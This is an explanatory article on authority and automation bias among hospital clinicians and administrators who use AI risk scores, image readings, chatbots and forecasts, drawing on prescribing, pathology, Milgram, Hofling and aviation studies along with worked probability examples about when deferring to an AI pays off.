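# Authority bias and uncritical trust in AI predictions among hospital clinicians and administrators

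## What is uncritical trust in an AI prediction, and where does it arise in hospitals?

Uncritical trust in an AI prediction means acting on a computer model's output without asking whether it is likely to be right in the case at hand. It can arise when hospitals use software to estimate which patients on a ward are about to deteriorate, mark suspicious areas on scans, answer doctors' questions in prose or forecast how many beds will be free tomorrow. Some of this software is clinical decision support, which gives clinicians alerts, scores or recommendations about a particular patient. The rest mostly serves managers. In both cases, someone is supposed to weigh the output against whatever else they know, but sometimes they don't. Researchers have studied this lapse as authority bias and automation bias. The opposite mistake, ignoring a correct prediction, can harm a patient just as much.

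These tools are now common, at least in the United States. In a federal data brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI inside their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. They counted as predictive AI any statistical or machine-learning model that classifies people or gives them a risk score, which estimates how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition. Hospitals in multi-hospital systems were more likely to have such models (86%) than independent hospitals (37%). The survey was usually filled in by the chief information officer, who knows what the hospital has installed but may know much less about who looks at the predictions. Among physicians who answered the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on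 Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% had at least one AI application in their practice, much of it for paperwork.

### Authority bias and automation bias

Authority bias means giving a claim more weight than its source's reliability on the question warrants, because of who or what the source is. *Cognitive biases as interrupters in evidence based practice decision-making* (Eldredge and Hill, 2025) describes it as deference out of proportion to the extent or range of an authority's expertise. A junior doctor who gives a cardiologist's opinion on a rash as much weight as the cardiologist's opinion on a heart murmur shows this bias, even though the cardiologist is a real expert. Similarly, a model's good record of predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in adults does not show that its predictions about children are reliable.

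Agreeing with an authority does not prove authority bias. *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making* reports an experiment in which participants chose a diagnosis after seeing what others had decided. In the 1,119 decisions where one of those others was a medical director, participants sided with the director 75% of the time. They may have been deferring to the director, or the evidence may have favoured the director's diagnosis. To separate these explanations, the researchers calculated how probable each disease was from the information available, then compared scenarios of equal probability with and without the director. Only a difference between those scenarios would count as evidence of authority bias. A similar experiment could test trust in AI. Researchers could show clinicians identical advice, tell some that it came from a colleague and others that it came from an algorithm,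 and check whether any difference in their response exceeds the real difference in reliability.

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output in place of one's own checking, even when other available information contradicts it. The term grew out of research on aviation and other automated work. Its defining feature is the missing check, so a person can show automation bias without thinking highly of the machine. A nurse late in a shift might stop counting a patient's breaths because the monitor will sound if anything is wrong, yet still consider the monitor a nuisance. A doctor makes a different error by examining the patient, reading the notes and repeating the blood test, then letting a model's score override all of it because the model came from a famous university. The doctor did the checks but gave the score too much weight.

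In practice the two often occur together. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), on reading bone marrow smears, argues that automation bias is most dangerous when the operator is short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. It adds that pathologists will see a validated and approved AI as authoritative. Hildt's *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) argues that users may treat AI as an "epistemic authority", a source whose output is in itself a reason for belief, and so feel compelled to follow it. Both papers offer this as a plausible account, but neither measures it. In one of Hildt's own cases, emergency dispatchers did not defer to their AI tool.

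### Commission and omission errors

Automation bias can lead people to act when they shouldn't or fail to act when they should. Acting on a machine's wrong advice is called a commission error. Electrocardiogram machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, print an automated interpretation at the top of the trace, and that interpretation is sometimes wrong. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study of traces that the software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients received unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

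An omission error is failing to act because the machine raised no warning. Suppose a doctor enters a prescription that interacts dangerously with a drug the patient already takes. The prescribing software normally warns of such interactions, but this time no warning appears, and the doctor signs the prescription.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that produced both errors. The researchers asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was unsafe for that patient. The system gave correct alerts for some patients, no alerts for others, and faulty alerts for the rest, failing to flag the unsafe medicine and flagging a safe one instead. Students missed the unsafe medicine in 49% of scenarios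 without alerts and in 78% with faulty alerts. They left out a safe medicine in 7% of scenarios without alerts and in 64% when the system falsely flagged it. The system included a standard drug reference, and the researchers had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check.

The same experiment shows why hospitals buy such systems. When the alerts were correct, students missed the unsafe medicine in only 8% of scenarios. The effects may differ in size for experienced doctors today, because the subjects were students and the alerts were simpler than current AI. Still, students did worse with faulty support than with no support.

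Omission errors are probably the harder of the two for a hospital to notice, because a missing alert, unlike a false one, leaves no entry in the record. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, guidance for staff of the English health service, warns of this risk with software that flags likely serious scans for radiologists to read first. Radiologists still read every scan, but under pressure they may come to treat a missing flag as a sign of low risk and look less carefully. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* also notes reports that automation bias is strongest when the machine classifies a case as normal.

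### Four kinds of output

**Risk scores and alerts** appear in the patient's record, and the software may also send a message when a score crosses a threshold. A ward nurse often sees the score or alert first, then a doctor or a rapid-response team. They decide whether to re-examine the patient, order blood tests, start antibiotics or arrange a transfer to intensive care. This is the most common use of predictive AI in American hospitals. Chang and colleagues found that 92% of the hospitals that had predictive models in 2024 used them to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness.

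**Image readings** go to radiologists, pathologists and other specialists who interpret scans and slides. The software may reorder the queue of scans or mark a region that looks suspicious. In breast screening, it can act as a second reader alongside a human. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, generative AI drafts the radiology report and a physician reviews it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *27% of health systems pay for commercial AI licenses*. The specialists then decide which scan to read next, whether to recall a patient for further tests, and what to write to the doctor who ordered the scan. That doctor may see only the finished report, with no sign of which parts software drafted.

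A **large language model** (LLM), such as ChatGPT, is an AI trained on text that answers users' questions in fluent prose. A doctor might ask one which diagnoses fit a set of symptoms, or what the current guideline recommends, and then choose a test or drug based on the answer. In the American Medical Association survey, 39% of physicians used AI to summarize research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* reports, citing NBC News, that about 65% of US doctors used the chatbot OpenEvidence in April 2026. This figure may be much higher because the sources define use differently.

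It is especially hard to judge how far to trust an LLM's answers. A hospital can count how often a sepsis score was right, because the score is used to predict the same condition in every patient. LLMs are asked a different question each time, and a good record on drug doses is weak evidence that an LLM will be right about rare infections. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has been accumulating.

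**Operational forecasts** concern the running of the hospital, such as how many patients will arrive tonight, who is likely to go home tomorrow and how many nurses a shift will need. Bed managers, discharge coordinators, nursing supervisors and executives use them to decide when to open or close beds, postpone planned operations and call in extra staff. The federal survey has no separate category for bed or staffing forecasts. The nearest is scheduling, and the share of hospitals with predictive AI that used it for this purpose rose from 51% in 2023 to 67% in 2024. A wrong forecast harms patients less directly than a wrong diagnosis, for example by leaving a ward with too few nurses, but it can affect many patients at once.

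### How much an alert is worth

People easily confuse two measures of how well an alert system works. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 50 will deteriorate. The system flags 100 patients, and 30 of those deteriorate.

| | Deteriorate | Stay stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. Here it is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which is 30 out of 100, or 30%.

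A nurse who receives an alert needs to know its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who actually deteriorate. In this hospital that share is 30%, so most alerts are false alarms, but a flagged patient is still six times as likely to deteriorate as the average patient (5%). Checking the patient is clearly worthwhile, but treating everyone based on the flag alone would mean treating 70 people who did not need it. Unflagged patients have a risk of 20 in 900, or about 2%, which is some reassurance. But a ward that relied on the system to find deteriorating patients would miss all 20 of them, who make up 40% of the patients who deteriorate.

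Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose the hospital moves the same software to a unit where only 10 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, and it still catches 60% of them and wrongly flags about 7% of the stable ones. Of every 1,000 patients, it will flag 6 who deteriorate and about 73 who do not. The positive predictive value falls from 30% to about 8%, even though the software has not changed. This is one reason for local validation, which means testing a model on a hospital's own patients before relying on it.

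### When following the advice is a mistake

A clinician who acts on a well-tested AI score without understanding how it works may be behaving sensibly, much like one who relies on a laboratory result. Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning extends. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* reports London's argument that clinical decisions do not always rest on a full causal explanation, and that reliable performance across different conditions can sometimes matter more than a transparent process. It contrasts this with Kerasidou and Kerasidou's view that authority in medicine also requires theoretical understanding and the ability to justify a judgment, which accurate outputs alone do not supply. The second view still allows a clinician to act on a reliable score, but not to treat the score as sufficient justification.

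Trust should therefore be judged by whether it matches the AI's reliability in each case. Over-reliance is following wrong AI advice when one's own judgment would have been right, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice when one's own judgment is wrong. To detect either, researchers need to know what the person thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a procedure in which participants decide, see the advice and decide again. Participants have over-relied if they switch from a right answer to follow wrong advice, and under-relied if they keep a wrong answer despite right advice. If the first answer and the advice agree, researchers learn nothing about reliance, so a hospital that only counts how often its doctors agree with the software learns very little about their reliance on it.

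Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Nobody can do this every time, since a doctor who always knew when the advice was wrong would hardly need it. A more realistic aim is for doctors to base their trust on how accurate the system has been for similar patients.

Asking staff whether they trust a system is a poor way to find out how much they rely on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and point out that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. For example, a nurse who doubts a sepsis alert may still have to arrange a blood test because the hospital requires one after every alert. Their review also found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of those used novices, so the findings may not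 apply to experienced consultants.

Even with good data, it can be hard to judge whether people trust an AI prediction too much or too little. Hildt describes software that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it was faster and had higher sensitivity than the dispatchers, but its positive predictive value was lower. In a randomised trial on live calls, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers working alone. They seem to have largely disregarded the software, although time pressure and opaque systems are usually thought to make people too trusting. They may have under-relied on a tool that could have saved lives, or they may have been wary of false alarms, each of which could send an ambulance away from someone who needed it. Hildt notes that no study has looked into their reasons.

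## Why do people stop checking a source that seems to know more?

Much of what researchers believe about uncritical trust in AI comes from older work on why people obey or believe each other. The best-known experiments date from the 1960s and 1970s, and two of them took place on hospital wards. Participants who followed bad instructions did so for various reasons, only some of which apply when the instruction comes from a machine.

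### Milgram's obedience experiments

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men from around New Haven, Connecticut, for what they thought was a study of memory at Yale University. A rigged draw made each man the teacher and Milgram's accomplice the learner. The learner sat strapped to a chair in the next room while the teacher tested him on pairs of words. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to give him an electric shock, starting at 15 volts and rising in 15-volt steps to 450. The shocks were fake, but nearly all the men believed they were real.

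At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on, using up to four set phrases of increasing firmness. The experimenter could not punish a refusal, and the teachers knew they could keep their $4.50 whatever happened. Even so, 26 of the 40 (65%) went to 450 volts. Many sweated and trembled, and some called the experiment senseless but continued. Milgram had described the set-up to 14 Yale psychology students, who predicted on average that about 1% of people would go that far.

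Milgram later varied the procedure many times. *The Obedience Experiments*, a chapter reviewing this work, lists the results of 19 versions, including these:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Original version | 26 of 40 |
| Office building in another town instead of Yale | 19 of 40 |
| Experimenter gives his orders by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| An apparently ordinary participant gives the orders | 4 of 20 |
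| Two other teachers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give contradictory orders | 0 of 20 |
| Another teacher presses the switches | 37 of 40 |

In most of the later versions the learner also shouted and demanded to be let out, but this alone made little difference to obedience. *The Obedience Experiments* points out that more people defied the experimenter than obeyed him in 11 of the 19 versions, so the famous 65% obedience rate describes only some of the situations Milgram tried. Most versions had only 20 or 40 participants, which makes single comparisons unreliable, so Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled 21 versions with 740 participants in *Meta-Milgram*. They found that 43.6% of participants went to the maximum shock. Eight factors affected the odds, including the experimenter's legitimacy, directiveness and consistency, and his distance from the teacher.

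The results do not seem limited to 1960s America. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Obedience Experiments at 50* reports that obedience rates were unrelated to the year of the study and averaged 61% in American studies and 66% elsewhere. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that 36 of 40 participants in one condition pressed all ten switches on their machine. That machine stopped at 150 volts, so the figure is weak evidence of how many would have gone to 450.

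It is less clear what the men in Milgram's experiments were deferring to. Blass (1999), in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, discusses the difference between being *in* authority (being in charge) and being *an* authority (knowing a lot about something). Milgram at first thought he was studying the power of someone in charge, and told an interviewer that medical authority was different because it rests on expertise. Some critics replied that the men had simply trusted a scientist who seemed to understand the equipment and had told them the shocks would do no lasting damage. In 1983 Milgram accepted that his experimenter had both kinds of authority, and welcomed the idea of experiments to separate them.

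Blass showed college students a film of one of Milgram's participants and asked them to rank six possible reasons for the man's obedience. The experimenter's expertise came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and his right to give orders was second at 2.40. The gap was not statistically significant, and the students were guessing at someone else's motives about 30 years later. An anecdote also points towards expertise. One participant, an electrical engineer, stopped at 255 volts. When the experimenter assured him that the shocks caused no permanent damage, he replied that he knew from his own work what shocks did to people.

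The distinction matters for AI because a sepsis score may be based on good information but has no power to give anyone orders. Milgram's results have little bearing on belief in a computer's prediction if his participants obeyed mainly because the experimenter was running the session, and more if they relied on the experimenter's knowledge.

Other researchers think that many participants were willing helpers. Drawing on a re-examination of Milgram's evidence, *Engaged followership and toxic science* argues that science can be used to justify harmful acts because people value it. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, researchers asked participants why they had obeyed orders to shock someone, and the needs of science came up 31 times out of 70. A doctor who follows an AI because the hospital presents it as progress might have a similar motive, though that is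 a guess.

### Two experiments with nurses

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues tested deference in working hospitals. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on duty, none of whom had met him. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, twice the 10 mg maximum daily dose on the label. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. Hospital rules forbade giving medication on a telephone order, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list.

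Twenty-one of the 22 nurses started to give the dose. A hidden observer stopped them before they reached the patient, and the drug was a harmless placebo. The researchers also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 of them said they would refuse.

The follow-up interviews are more useful for understanding AI than the headline figure because they show that nurses who acted the same way did so for different reasons. About half of the nurses who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high. They resemble people who show automation bias when using a machine, because they left out a check. The others saw that the dose exceeded the limit on the label but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe, which looks more like authority bias.

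Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 under conditions closer to ordinary hospital work, and only 2 of 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose.

| | Hofling, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Unknown doctor | Name of a real doctor the nurses knew |
| Drug | Invented, so unfamiliar | Valium, a common sedative |
| Colleagues | Nobody at hand to ask | Nurses could consult others |
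| Prepared to give the overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

Rank and Jacobson concluded that nurses who know a drug's dangers and can talk to each other will not give an overdose merely because a doctor orders it. Teaching material from JoVE, a publisher of science videos, attributes the drop in obedience to the chance to discuss the order. That may be right, but the experiment cannot show it because the caller, the drug and access to colleagues all changed at once. Knowing the drug could have been enough by itself, since a nurse who has given Valium many times does not need a colleague to tell her that a dose is far too large. Nursing may also have changed in the eleven years between the two studies.

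Hofling's experiment had no comparison condition on the wards, so we can't tell how much the nurses were responding to the caller's authority and how much they were following ward habits. The nurses said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when nurses refused, so a telephone order would hardly have seemed like a warning sign. The 33 people who predicted how they would respond were also a poor match for the 22 nurses who took the call, because most of the 33 were students and none was under pressure.

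The telephone call experiment seems not to have been repeated in modern times. The nearest evidence Simply Psychology describes is a 2020 simulation of emergencies involving children, in which 24 of 48 medical teams followed an incorrect drug order from an actor playing a senior doctor. This is a better guide to today's clinicians than either nurse study, although it tested whole teams and used a mannequin. It also suggests that neither 95% nor 11% is the normal rate of deference.

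People tend to underestimate how readily they defer to authority. In a 2025 study described by Simply Psychology, 414 adults expected far less obedience in Milgram's experiment than he had found, and less from themselves than from others. Telling half of them that 65% of Milgram's participants had obeyed did not significantly change what they expected of themselves. Hospitals should probably not rely much on staff's assurances that they would override an AI whenever it was wrong.

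### Explanations of deference

One explanation is that people follow a rule of thumb that someone who knows more than they do is probably right. They often judge who knows more from a title, a uniform or a confident manner, because they have no time to look into the person's record. Hofling's caller needed only to use the title "Dr" over the telephone. People keep using the rule because it usually works. It fails when someone shows these signs without having the knowledge, or is an expert in something else.

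Another explanation is that checking takes time and, with a good source, nearly always confirms what the source said. A nurse who rang the pharmacy about every prescription would find that almost all of them were fine, and her other patients would be waiting. This can lead to the same behaviour as the rule of thumb, even when the person isn't impressed by the source. A nurse who thinks the doctor is careless may still not have ten minutes to check.

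Deference is also easier when someone else seems responsible. Milgram argued that people who obey enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out another person's wishes and no longer feel responsible for the result. This fits the version of his experiment in which another teacher pressed the switches and 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end. It also fits Dr Smith's promise to sign the form. But nobody asked Hofling's nurses whether they felt responsible, and "a doctor's dose must be safe" is an opinion about the doctor's knowledge rather than about who is responsible.

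Krackow and Blass (1995), in *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses about orders the nurses had thought might harm a patient. According to JoVE, nurses who had refused reported a stronger sense of personal responsibility than those who had complied. However, the nurses were recalling past events, and refusing a dangerous order may well have led them to remember feeling responsible. Those who complied also had a reason to remember the decision as the doctor's.

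Finally, trusting a source can make people pay less attention to everything else. This fits the nurses who did not notice that the dose was over the limit printed on the box. They were holding the box, but the doctor had already told them how much to give, so they had little reason to check the label for the dose and never weighed it against the doctor's order. A reminder that doctors make mistakes might have helped the nurses who saw the limit, but the others would first have had to notice it.

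### From people to machines

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka applied these ideas to computers, mainly in aircraft cockpits. In *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids* (1996), they traced automation bias to people applying the rule of thumb about experts to machines. The machine also saves effort, which is usually why it is installed.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students did a simple simulated flying task that involved watching several gauges and responding to certain readings. Some had only the gauges, while others also had a computer that monitored the gauges and told them when to act. The gauges were always right, and the computer was right most of the time.

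When the computer failed to mention an event, the students using it responded correctly only 59% of the time, while students without a computer responded correctly to 97% of the same events. Missing an event because the computer didn't mention it is called an omission error. When the computer recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, which is called a commission error. As in the prescribing experiment with Australian medical students, participants had the information they needed to catch the mistake throughout.

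These were students with little at stake, but professional pilots made similar errors in a flight simulator. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998) that some pilots remembered seeing confirming signals that had not been there. The researchers tried to make some of the pilots feel more accountable, but this did not significantly affect their performance. Regardless of this attempt, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This resembles the finding about nurses and responsibility and has the same weakness, because conscientious pilots may both check more and feel more accountable.

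Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey put more emphasis on attention in their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), which combined research on automation bias and on complacency, meaning too little monitoring of an automated system. They found that complacency appears mostly when people have several tasks competing for their attention. People with nothing else to do tend to keep checking the machine, while busy people shift their attention to other tasks if it seems to be working well. This is reasonable as long as the machine does work.

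Parasuraman and Manzey also drew on experiments in which people looked at the contradicting information and still followed the machine, apparently without taking it in. If this is common, a record showing that a doctor opened the blood results before accepting an AI's diagnosis is weak evidence that the doctor considered them. The review found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices. It concluded that simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and that training and instructions did not eliminate automation bias. Most of the research it covered came from aviation and process control, where people can usually check the machine against an instrument reading. Clinicians often have no such reading and may have to rely on a vague history and a scan that two specialists would read differently, so checking is harder and its result less certain.

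Shared responsibility is harder to apply to software, which cannot promise to sign a form as Dr Smith could. But people working in groups often make less effort because they expect others to do their share, and Parasuraman and Manzey suggest that a person may rely on an automated aid in the same way, as if it were a member of the team. A clinician may also feel that the hospital vouched for the system by buying it.

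### When deferring is the better bet

Deferring to a well-tested source, such as a laboratory result, can be sensible, and a simple case shows how much it can help. Suppose a clinician and an AI each answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. The AI is right with probability *p* and the clinician with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong when the clinician is wrong than when the clinician is right.

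As there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The AI alone is right with probability *p*(1 − *a*), and the clinician alone with probability *a*(1 − *p*). The chance that the AI is right, given that they disagree, is therefore:

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *p*)]

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the clinician 80%, the formula gives 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%. A clinician who has no other information should side with the AI. The result is above 50% whenever *p* is larger than *a*, so on these assumptions the more accurate party is always more likely to be right.

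Now take a group of patients for whom the AI is right only 60% of the time, while the clinician is as good as before. The chance that the AI is right in a disagreement falls to 0.12 / 0.44, or 27%. Per 1,000 patients, the two cases look like this:

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 480 |
| Only the AI right | 180 | 120 |
| Only the clinician right | 80 | 320 |
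| Both wrong | 20 | 80 |

Suppose that 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients belong to the group on which the AI does badly. A clinician who always defers to the AI will be right about 870 patients, against 800 for one who always trusts their own judgment, so deferring is better overall. Within the group of 100, however, deferring gives 60 right answers, while the clinician's own judgment would give 80. The best policy is to defer only for the other 900, which would give 890 right answers in total.

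That is possible only if the clinician can tell which group a patient is in. If the AI does badly with dialysis patients, whose blood tests are often abnormal, any doctor on the ward can identify them, but if it does badly on images from one make of scanner, the radiologist may not know which images those are. A clinician who cannot tell the groups apart does best by always deferring to the AI, since it is right in about 63% of disagreements across the whole hospital. The 100 patients then get worse care than they would have had without the AI, even though everyone has acted reasonably. Only someone who compares the AI's answers with the outcomes for each group will discover the problem. Frequent disagreement is a clue, because the clinician and the AI disagree on 44% of patients in the weak group and 26% of the rest.

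The same reasoning applies to Hofling's nurses. Doctors are usually right about doses, so it is sensible for a nurse to defer to them in general. But their general record is a poor guide to the unusual case in which an unknown caller orders twice the maximum dose on the label. Only the nurses who noticed the dose could have known that this order was different.

The formula leaves out the harm a wrong decision could do. If the AI warns of sepsis and the clinician disagrees, a 27% chance that the AI is right would still justify another blood test, because missing sepsis can be fatal, but not a risky operation. The formula also uses a single figure for the AI's accuracy, although a "yes" and a "no" from the same system can differ greatly in reliability. And clinicians can often examine the patient again or ask a colleague instead of picking a side.

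### When the errors are not independent

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. A clinician and an AI often work from the same notes and images, so a missing test result or a blurred scan can mislead both. An AI that learned from doctors' diagnoses may also have learned their mistakes. Hildt notes that in the Copenhagen trial of software that analyzed emergency calls, the dispatchers and the software missed the same patients, although the software missed fewer.

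Suppose the AI and the clinician in the first example are both wrong about 80 patients in 1,000 instead of 20, while their overall accuracy stays at 90% and 80%. Only the AI is right about 120 patients, and only the clinician is right about 20. They disagree less often, and when they do, the AI is right 86% of the time instead of 69%. Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for siding with whichever of them is more accurate. In the group where the AI is less accurate than the clinician, its chance of being right in a disagreement drops from 27% to 17% if both are wrong about 150 patients in 1,000.

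Agreement, however, becomes less reassuring when the errors are shared. With independent errors, the human and the machine agree about 740 patients and are wrong about 20 of them, or 3%. With shared errors, they agree about 860 and are wrong about 80, or 9%. Hardly anyone would look at these 80 cases again, because the human and the machine gave the same answer.

A clinician who sees the AI's answer before forming a view may not give an independent second opinion, even when the two have different information. If the AI's "no pneumonia" leads a radiologist to look less closely at the scan, the radiologist will tend to miss what the AI missed. The hospital will then record two opinions in agreement, although the second was partly based on the first.

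## What do speed, confidence and explanations add to an AI's influence?

Two equally accurate AI systems can influence clinicians differently, depending on when the answer appears and how it is presented. For example, an answer may appear before the clinician has looked at the scan, give a risk to one decimal place, or include a paragraph of reasons. Researchers have tested some of these features on clinicians, and others only on volunteers doing unrelated tasks.

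### Seeing the AI's answer first

Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgments to shift toward the first figure or answer they see. Clinicians often see an AI's output first, because it can be ready before they open the record.

Pathologists are good subjects for testing this because they routinely estimate by eye the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. If they overestimate it, a genetic test on the sample can come back falsely negative. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage in 20 images. Just over half of the experts had more than 15 years' experience. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a real model that was very accurate on about half of the images but substantially wrong on the rest.

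The researchers treated each final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own first estimate + *w* × AI's estimate

A pathologist who ignores the AI has a *w* of 0, and one who copies it has a *w* of 1. One who first said 20%, saw the AI's 40% and settled on 30% has a *w* of 0.5. Across all 560 assisted estimates, the pathologists' own first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, although moving 50% would generally be rational if the advice is independent and well meant. By that standard, the pathologists did not rely too much on the AI overall. But they still gave its estimate some weight, though less, when it was worse than their own.

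On average the AI made the experts' estimates more accurate, but it moved slightly more of them to the wrong side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing, than to the correct side. In 38 of the 560 cases (7%), an expert moved from the correct side to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate, while in 29 cases a correct AI estimate moved an expert the other way.

The 7% figure is hard to interpret. It is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it understates the risk when the AI is wrong. But no group repeated the task without AI, and estimates made by eye vary from day to day, so some experts would probably have crossed the threshold anyway. The weight of 0.44 may also be too high, since a second estimate can land near the AI's simply because both are close to the truth.

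The experiment also cannot show whether the order mattered, because the AI's figure was on the screen during every assisted judgment. In a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians diagnosed better than with conventional resources whether they received the AI's opinion first or second, so an early answer does not necessarily do harm overall. Asking people to judge first may make them too sceptical. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, an experiment outside medicine, participants who had already decided felt more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted right advice.

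### When the AI repeats a clinician's mistake

An AI can also make an existing mistake harder to correct. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) examined this in an earlier analysis of the same experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. They looked at cases in which the expert's first and final estimates were both more than five percentage points off. When the AI's figure was within 15 points of the first estimate and wrong in the same direction, it had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate, and the expert's own figure had 0.25. When the AI's figure was more than 15 points away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. The experts were also more confident when the AI agreed with their mistake, at 3.87 on a five-point scale against 3.24 when it did not.

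Here the agreement came from a shared error, so the extra confidence was misplaced. The weights are less certain than they look, because it is hard to tell which of two close numbers the final estimate followed, and because the researchers filtered the close cases, but not the distant ones, by direction of error.

Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study by Rosenbacke in which physicians judged the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none changed a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. A study that counts only changed answers will miss such errors.

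### Ten seconds to decide

In the pathology experiment, half of the images in each session had a ten-second countdown and blurred before the time ran out.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Right judgments overturned by wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
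| Average error in those overturned cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Hurried experts gave the AI's advice more weight, but wrong advice overturned their judgments no more often than without time pressure. When it did overturn them, the hurried experts made larger errors, though each group had only 19 cases, so this difference could easily be chance. The countdown made unaided estimates worse and had little effect on assisted ones. An expert with only ten seconds may be right to rely more on an AI estimate that is fairly good.

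Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to strengthen the effect of an AI that agreed with a mistake, but the effect was weaker under time pressure. Without the countdown, every extra 10 points between the AI's figure and the expert's first estimate left the final estimate about 6.5 points further from the AI's figure. With the countdown, it was 5.6 points further. The researchers suggest that hurried experts moved towards the AI whether or not it agreed with them, which would mean that time pressure replaced one bias with another.

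Research outside medicine is mixed too. Some studies found that people relied more on automation when short of time, and others found that they relied on it less. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues note in *What's the Difference?* (2026) that in one experiment on predicting students' performance, people who had 25 seconds disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people who had 10. Pressure on a hospital ward comes from queues and interruptions rather than a time limit on each image, so none of these results transfers directly.

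### Exact figures

A risk score of 14.3% looks more carefully worked out than "about 15%". The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments by Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues in which people read exact figures this way. When volunteers judged people who had supposedly answered geography questions, they thought those who said "20.85 miles" were more confident than those who said "21 miles". In a price-guessing game, volunteers preferred advisers who suggested figures like $63 over those who said $60.

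When people make estimates, precision is a sensible cue to accuracy. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that precision carried information beyond their stated confidence. Someone who says "21 miles" may be rounding because they are unsure. But a computer prints as many decimal places as its designer chose, however uncertain the prediction is.

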